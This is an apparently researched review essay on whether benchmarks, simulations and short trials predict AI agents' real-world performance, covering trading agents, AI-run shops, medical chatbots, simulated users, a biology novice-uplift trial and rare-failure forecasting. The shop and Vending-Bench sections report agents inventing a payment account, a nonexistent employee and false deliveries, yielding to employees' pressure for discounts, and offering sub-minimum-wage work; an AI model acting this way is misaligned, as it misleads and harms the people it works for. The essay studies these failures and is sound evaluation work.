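The company's second group of agents traded on Hyperliquid from June 2026, mostly on paper with $10,000 each. By late July they had lost $217,000 in total, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders. That sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and four days is a very short period for a comparison.

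These agents also typically chose leverage of five times their stake, in both calm and volatile markets. When prices moved sharply, the exchange's rules would force some of them to close their positions at a loss. The simulator forced these closures later than the real exchange would have and left out some trading costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

The agents showed no clear advantage in either the backtests or the live fleets. But the two used different models and markets, and nobody ran the same agents through both, so the similar results don't show how well a backtest predicts live performance.

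### Why a live trial needs so long

A live trial provides very little data about profit because each trading day happens only once. An agent can repeat a coding task 300 times, but it can trade live on 7 October 2026 only once, and a model released after that date can't do so at all. Running 100 copies on the same day doesn't help much, because the same market movements affect them all.

The Sharpe ratio gives a rough idea of how long a trial has to be. If the yearly ratio is *S* and the trial lasts *T* years, the expected *t*-statistic, which compares the average return with its uncertainty, is

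$$t = S \times \sqrt{T}$$

Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its *t*-statistic is at least about 2. A strategy with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years for its expected *t* to reach 2, and its measured *t* would still fall below 2 about half the time. A trial would have to last about 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years to an expected *t* of 2 |
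|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.2 (about 50 trading days) |

A 50-day test like LiveTradeBench can therefore detect only an extraordinary strategy. Recording returns every minute instead of every day doesn't shorten the trial needed, because uncertainty about the average yearly return depends on how long the trial runs. The calculation also assumes the strategy stays equally good throughout. Developers replace their models every few months, so the agent under test would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

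Even impressive live results can fall short of this standard. QuantAgents, a system of several cooperating agents, reportedly gained 98% to 112% in live trading in mainland China and Hong Kong, with Sharpe ratios of 1.76 to 2.02. The trial lasted at most nine months, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. If the Sharpe ratios are annualized, *t* is at most 2.02 × √0.75, or about 1.75. The result is encouraging, but developers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

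### What each kind of test is good for

A clean backtest is a better test of whether an agent can choose stocks than a short live trial. Researchers can run it with several seeds in rising and falling markets, and compare thousands of decisions with random choices made on the same days. Wang's agents made 9,101 buy and sell decisions, which returned an average of −0.10% relative to the market over five days (interval −0.30% to 0.09%). This rules out a large advantage far more convincingly than one agent's returns over a few weeks could.

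A short live trial can reveal practical faults that a backtest may miss. In one 48-hour period, a software limit prevented Barton and colleagues' agents from placing protective orders for 24 of 35 new positions. A backtest that assumes every order goes through would not have shown this problem.

Both kinds of test can measure an agent's behaviour much faster than its skill. Wang added an instruction to keep 30% of the money in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. The share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, but the effect on profit was too noisy to measure.

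Agents still need to be checked in live use, because whether they follow such rules depends on the harness. Both of the company's systems let users set a slider for how often their agent should trade. In DX Terminal Pro, the slider limited what a written strategy could make the agent do. In the second system, agents traded far more often than the slider allowed if the written strategy called for it. A company could notice this mismatch within days.

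The company can also combine the two methods in a paired test. It would trade live with a small sum for a month, then run the same orders through the backtest for the same days. It should use the recorded orders rather than ask the model again, since the model might decide differently. The market's rises and falls affect both results equally, so the difference mostly reflects costs, delays and failed orders. If the backtest predicts a gain of 0.10% per trade but real trades cost 0.15% more than it assumed, the strategy loses money, and a few weeks may be enough to find out.

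A small trial can't show what happens with larger sums or thousands of similar agents. The company would have to increase the amount in stages and repeat the comparison at each one. It would still have no control over how many other people run the same model.

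## A shop, patients and a laboratory: direct tests with people in them

Unlike a trading agent, which can make or lose money without talking to anyone, an agent that runs a shop or gives medical advice depends on what people ask it, what they leave out and what they do with the answer. In three cases, researchers had results from a simulated or written test before they ran a trial with people. Only the medical study comes close to a paired test, because the researchers gave the same models the same cases with and without people.

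### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent looked up products, emailed suppliers, set prices and sent a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting unsold stock at cost.

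A formula simulated the customers. For each product, a language model chose a reference price, the usual daily sales and an elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to the price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. The software then adjusted sales for the weekday, the weather and the range of products, and added random noise. A language model also wrote the suppliers' emails, so the agent could ask suppliers questions, but customers could only buy or not buy.

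Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. The one person who tried the task finished with $844, and every other model averaged less than $600. Sonnet was inconsistent, increasing its net worth in only three of its five runs. In the shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business was closed. When the daily fee kept coming off its balance, it tried to contact the FBI.

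Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, an experiment with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat system. The shop lost money, according to the results Anthropic published in June 2025.

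Bargaining caused much of the shop's losses. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and it gave away some items for free, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the largest single fall in the shop's value came from buying cubes that it then sold at a loss. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On an item that costs $2 and normally sells for $2.50, a 25% discount turns a profit of 50 cents into a loss of about 12 cents. Nobody could ask for a discount in Vending-Bench, so the benchmark couldn't test whether an agent would refuse one.

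The agent also made mistakes without any pressure from customers. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it also told people to pay into an account it had made up.

Vending-Bench did give some warning of the shop's strangest episode. On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. As in the benchmark run that ended with the FBI, a false statement about supplies led to increasingly elaborate ones, though two episodes can't show how often this happens.

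The shop and the benchmark differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The shop used a different Claude model from the benchmark's winner, with different tools. It was also partly simulated: Andon Labs played the wholesaler and was the only recipient of the agent's emails. The customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so it might have lost less money in an ordinary office.

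### What later versions of the shop fixed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices and waiting times went up, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business added machines in New York and London.

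Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic made a second agent chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same tendency to please. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the manager.

Customers could still fool the agents. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids this. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to work as a guard. Another employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had won an election to run the business.

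Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same months, so we can't tell from its figures how much each change contributed. Its staff, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they quickly manipulated the agent. Part of the apparent progress in Anthropic's office may therefore have come from staff pressing less for deals.

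Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an agent called Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the concept and the stock and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that stock control remained a problem. Andon Labs also has agents running cafés, and Fortune (2026) reports that one agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. These businesses test far more of a manager's work than a fridge does, but with a single model in a single shop, luck and location can affect the results as much as the agent's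 skill.

The simulations have also grown. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an "Arena" version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* also tests work at individual sites and examines how results change with the size of the business. Longer runs are a better test of whether an agent loses track of what it is doing. To predict what happened in Anthropic's office, a simulation would also need customers who argue, lie and return the next day to repeat the tactics that worked.

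### Patients who leave things out

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues ran with the general public. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the main figures. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each of 1,298 people in Britain read about a case as if it were their own, named a likely condition and chose what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

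When the researchers typed in the full scenario, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The gap is about 60 points for identifying the condition but only 12 for choosing the action. The models were therefore mediocre judges of urgency even with perfect information, and clearer questions from users would have improved those judgments only a little. Almost all of the failure to identify the condition arose in the exchange between the model and the person.

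A model that is nearly always right can produce such a result because three steps must all succeed. The user has to supply the important symptoms, the model has to suggest the right condition, and the user has to pick it out from the other suggestions. If each step succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all three succeed 34% of the time (0.7³). The 70% is invented, but the trial found failures at every step.

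About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains but not where or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion. The team studied only about 30 conversations in detail, so that share is probably rough.

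Small differences in wording could also change the advice. A doctor writing an exam question usually includes the phrase that matters, but a participant may leave it out. Two participants had the same scenario of bleeding on the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model correctly advised the one who described the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but it advised the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room.

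### Whether exam questions and simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted what happened with people. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that in 26 of 30 comparisons, the models' scores on the exam questions were higher than the results of people using the models. In some comparisons, the models scored above 80% while their users scored below 20%.

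The error in the exam scores varied too much to correct by subtracting a fixed amount, as one could with a constant error in a robot simulator. Some of the 30 comparisons would need a correction of more than 60 points, while in four the exam score wasn't too high at all. Someone who had only the exam scores could have guessed that users would do worse, but not by how much or on which cases.

In the other check, a second language model received the scenario and played the participant in a conversation with the chatbot. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and didn't reflect how people behaved, according to The Decoder, even though the setup looks much closer to the target setting because the chatbot has to get its information from a conversation. One reason, according to *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express,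 is that real people often left out relevant information that simulated patients would have supplied.

The simulation thus rarely produced the kinds of conversation that went wrong. If simulated patients almost never forget to say where the pain is, running more simulations or reweighting the results won't show how the chatbot handles patients who do forget.

Outside experts raised two objections to the trial. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg quoted by heise online, finds the comparison with models "alone" somewhat misleading because people with experience of language models probably wrote those queries. The 94.9% is therefore best read as what the models can do when given a complete and competent description. Her objection doesn't weaken the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, which did no worse without a chatbot.

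The other objection is that the participants weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up cases differently from their own. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts without reading it in a text, but may also be frightened or embarrassed. The trial replaced simulated patients with people acting as patients, and real illness could make the result better or worse.

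The models are also old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model used in the trial, and that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Models that ask the right questions could recover some of the information that users leave out, but they would help less with users who misunderstand or ignore the answer. The sixfold figure comes from OpenAI's own data and measures how often models ask questions, not whether users make better decisions.

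*SymptomAI* (2026) tests follow-up questions directly and on a much larger scale. Through the Fitbit app, it randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to one of five versions of a symptom-checking conversation, some of which prompted the model to ask questions. Doctors judged the model's list of possible conditions. This design can show whether questions draw out better information, but a good list doesn't guarantee that the user will act on it. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from 2026. Bean's team plans to run versions of the trial in other countries and languages.

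### Simulated users as stand-ins for people

The problem extends beyond medicine, because many tests of customer-service agents also rely on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, the family of tests that includes the simulated airline desk. The study used the same agent throughout, so it could directly measure the difference between simulated and real users.

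The simulated users were more cooperative than real people and varied less from one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. They also often rated the agent higher than people did. A company that uses one model both to simulate its customers and to judge their satisfaction could therefore overestimate both how often its agent succeeds and how satisfied its customers are.

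Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulations understated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can cancel out in the average. If a simulation scores the agent 10 points too low on the difficult half of the tasks and 10 points too high on the other half, the overall score is right, but the forecast will be too low for a company whose customers mostly bring difficult problems.

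Replacing the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company whose customers are mostly in India would miss this if it looked only at the average over all users.

One remedy is to make simulated patients communicate badly on purpose. *VeriSim* (2026) tested medical models this way, and their accuracy fell by about 15 to 22 points. The larger Meditron-70B dropped from 78.4% to 62.8%, and the much smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2% to 41.8%. This method supplies part of what the Oxford simulation lacked. But the size of the drop depends on how unclear the researchers make the patients, and only data from real patients can show whether that level is realistic.

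Readers rated the *VeriSim* conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) explains that such ratings aren't enough, because judges who see one conversation at a time can miss differences that appear only across many. If, for example, one real patient in three forgets a symptom but only one simulated patient in twenty does, each simulated conversation may look natural even though the collection as a whole is far too easy. The paper therefore gives simulated users the tasks from 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas and compares how often real and simulated users show different kinds of behaviour.

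A simulator can also be good in one respect and poor in another. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared model-written patients, meant for training medical students, with human actors playing patients. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed from the actors in conversational style and emotional expression. Such simulated patients may be good enough for checking whether a chatbot knows the right diagnosis, but they're a poor basis for predicting whether a worried person will follow its advice.

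*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* still supports using simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, as long as researchers check claims about real users with people. A hospital could combine simulated and human trials using the roboticists' correction method, but it would need fewer human trials only if simulated patients tended to fail on the same cases as real ones, and the Oxford simulation was weak on this point.

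### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, models scored well on written tests before anyone ran a large trial. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such scores raised the concern that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But experts had written the questions, and written questions can't test whether someone can carry out the answers.

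Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. Like METR's trials with developers, the study compares people with and without the tool, a comparison that a model's own test score can't provide.

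The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates to decide how many people they needed. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) also predicted the result.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Forecast of the experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
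| Assumption behind the trial's size | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it provides little evidence about whether the models helped people finish the core tasks. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

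The trial is much better evidence against the forecasts. If 27% of the group with models had finished, there would have been about 21 successes instead of four, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The forecast for the internet group was also too high, but the gap between about nine expected successes and five actual ones could well be chance. The forecasters overestimated what novices could achieve with a model in eight weeks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, lists 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts on the panel, so a lack of relevant knowledge probably doesn't explain the error.

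Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The group with models also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few people who got a good start can produce a lead at many steps. In cell culture, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates there narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant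 among the 128 who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less secure because the group people were in may have affected whether they kept coming.

### Why help on paper was worth less at the bench

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of help on written biology problems. Novices worked on eight sets of problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

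The fourfold gain on paper and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory aren't directly comparable. The first was measured where novices rarely succeed on their own. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. The core tasks left plenty of room for a fourfold gain, but the group with models had no lead there.

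Lack of manual skill is clearly part of the explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how a skilled person does the work. But it can't have been the only obstacle, because both groups did much better than expected at cell culture, which experts had thought would be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

Some of the trouble came from the models' advice itself. In molecular cloning, another of the core tasks, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice has little to check an answer against. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

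Participants may also have used the models poorly, although everyone had four hours of training. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, but people who get stuck probably ask more questions, so this doesn't show that more use wouldn't help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone on written tasks often beat novices who had their help. The Oxford trial found the same pattern, so a model's score when working alone can overstate how well a person will do with its help, even when the task involves no manual work.

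The result comes from one laboratory in Massachusetts, using models from mid-2025. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

Other evidence suggests that more of the models' written ability carries over. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. The institute also found models more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. The first finding is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results, since many of their participants succeeded at single tasks, some of them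 without a model. Measuring how much the model contributed requires a comparison group of similar people who didn't have one. Project Fetch had such a group, but Claude helped most with software there.

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A repeat would probably need more people, more time or easier end points. If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as before, a model that doubled this rate would add only five successes among 76 people.

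## Predicting an untested domain from trends and test scores

A developer who must decide within days whether to release a new model can't wait for an eight-week trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, and often has no good simulator of the target setting. Developers do have many test scores, and researchers have tried to extrapolate from these by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, by estimating abilities that many tests draw on, and by using near misses in a small test to forecast rare failures in wide use.

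### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 100 minutes and *b* is 1, the model completes half of the 100-minute tasks and 91% of the ten-minute ones. It completes 80% of the 25-minute tasks, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

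Many uses need a success rate far above 80%. With *b* = 1, the 99% horizon is *h*/99, or about one minute for this model. METR's fits average a *b* of roughly 0.87, and this small change in steepness halves the horizon to about *h*/200, or half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but hasn't measured this.

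The curve also averages over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives GPT-5 the same two-hour job every day will therefore probably see it always succeed or always fail.

### Horizons outside software

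METR measured these horizons mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reanalysed published scores from other benchmarks and records of Tesla's driver-assistance software to see whether other kinds of tasks follow the same pattern.

Time horizons on programming problems, science questions and mathematics contests were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much like those on METR's own tasks. Horizons on tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

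Applying the software horizon to the other domains would have given the wrong horizon length and, for driving, the wrong growth rate too. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use completes 91% of ten-minute software tasks but only 17% of ten-minute computer-use tasks. Over two years, a horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months, but only 2.3-fold if it doubles every 20 months.

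Many of these figures are rough because some benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model. That isn't enough to work out both *h* and *b*, so METR assumed its usual value for the steepness, *b*. If a model solves 90% of a set of tasks that each take people 20 minutes, its horizon is three hours if *b* is 1 but only one hour if *b* is 2. This shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's on METR's own tasks, but it exaggerated the rate of progress on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where success falls much more steeply with task length.

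The driving figures come from records of how far cars went before the driver took over, and drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the 20-month figure may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving cars in general.

For some kinds of work, length barely predicts difficulty, so a time horizon means little. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Using price in place of length worked no better in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI's o1 did about as well on the expensive jobs as on the cheap ones.

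Even within a single domain, METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones. Developers can run and score benchmark tasks cheaply, so they can easily train models on similar ones. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

This gap may be constant or growing, and forecasts depend heavily on which. If measured horizons double every four months and horizons for real work are always a tenth as long, real-work horizons reach any given length about 13 months later. If real-work horizons double only every eight months, the gap widens by another factor of eight in two years. METR compared maintainers' verdicts with automatic tests and found that scores based on the verdicts rose more slowly, which is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

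### When the tasks are too short

Measuring a trend also requires a sufficient number of tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR's first set for having only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models progressed during 2025. If only those 14 tasks counted and *b* = 1, a model that solved eight would have a horizon nearly 80% longer than one that solved six.

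METR enlarged the task set in January 2026. The average doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although this comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models (METR, 2026). Then the new set also became too easy. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task, nobody can tell how much longer the tasks would have to be before it failed half of them.

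A forecast also depends on which years go into the trend. METR's first data suggested a doubling time of about seven months over the full period, but possibly four months using 2024 alone. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 64.

### Hidden abilities behind many test scores

The time horizon is a special case of *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare people who have answered different questions:

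$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, *d* is the difficulty of the question or test, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If θ is the logarithm of *h* and *d* is the logarithm of *t*, this is METR's curve, with *a* equal to *b*. METR estimates difficulty by timing people. Other researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a large table of scores, without timing anyone.

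An early version of this idea used several abilities at once. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that a small number of hidden abilities could account for the scores of about 100 public models. Scores on simpler, non-agentic tests were enough to predict precisely how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. If one model was tested on A and B and another on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C. The estimated abilities of new models rose in a roughly straight line over time, although the estimates did not use dates.

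Epoch uses the same method for its Capabilities Index. Only the difference between θ and *d* matters in the formula, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

An index value can't by itself predict a model's score on a test that no model has taken, because the test's difficulty is unknown. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty from the questions themselves. Its rubrics cover 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 0 for no demand and 5 or more for a very high one.

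A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, even if it knows the subject well. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict success from the 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

They then tested these predictions on questions they had held back. One measure is how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The other measure is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

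| Held back from training | Right answer rated above wrong one | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 84% | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

This is a good result, since the usual approach of applying a benchmark's average to every question scores 50% on the first measure. But the predictions got worse as the questions became less familiar, especially for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, where accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points when Zhou and colleagues held back whole benchmarks. They expect more varied training questions to restore the accuracy, but haven't shown this.

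The researchers also came closest to testing a new domain when they held back a whole benchmark. All 20 benchmarks consist of questions for language models, so the 75% is evidence about a new set of such questions, and the researchers have no comparable figure for physical work.

### Why the common factor may not extend to physical work

When models that do well on one test also do well on the others, their scores share a common statistical factor. This may be because the tests draw on the same ability, or because developers train each new model on more of everything the tests cover. Either way, the factor summarises only the tests that went into it. Adding another hundred coding tests would make it more precise but would provide no evidence about a physical task such as catching a ball.

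Suppose catching depends on both reasoning and reaction speed. Two models reason equally well, but one responds in a tenth of a second and the other in ten seconds. If the tests have no time limit, both models get the same index value, so anyone who relies on it will predict that they catch equally well.

Most of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used required no spatial reasoning or social understanding, and few required a model to interact with anything. The list of abilities they started from also leaves out processing speed, on the grounds that it isn't very informative about AI systems. That is reasonable for written questions, but a robot trying to catch a ball will miss it if it plans the right movement too late. A forecast for situations that depend on these abilities has to rest on an assumption, as it does for cases missing from a sandbox.

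The robot model MolmoAct did far better than Claude Mythos Preview on LIBERO's simulated arm, but an index based on code and mathematics would almost certainly have ranked Claude Mythos Preview higher. GPT-6 Astra's later success with a real arm suggests that general models can acquire such skills, but a forecaster with only digital test scores would have had little basis for predicting when they would.

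### From near misses to rare failures

Average scores also do little to predict failures that happen once in many thousands of uses. If a model answers 900 test queries without a failure, the surgeons' rule gives an upper limit of about 0.33% on its failure rate, which still allows about 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the 900 queries by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will answer it. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have a small chance of answering the same request next time. The researchers estimate this chance by sampling many responses or, with less computation, from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

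Next, they look at how the highest of these probabilities rise with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to forecast floods, suggests that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) = c \times n^{-k}$$

where *c* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest test queries and then extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. In an invented example, the left-hand side falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries:

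| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the probability | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 |

A developer could measure the first two rows and forecast the other two. Even if each query has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100,000 queries is 63%.

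Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of forecasts for the riskiest query, 72% were within a factor of ten. In that set, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release an unsafe model.

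The errors were very uneven. For the riskiest query, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. But the average absolute error was below two percentage points, which suggests that the worst misses mostly involved tiny probabilities.

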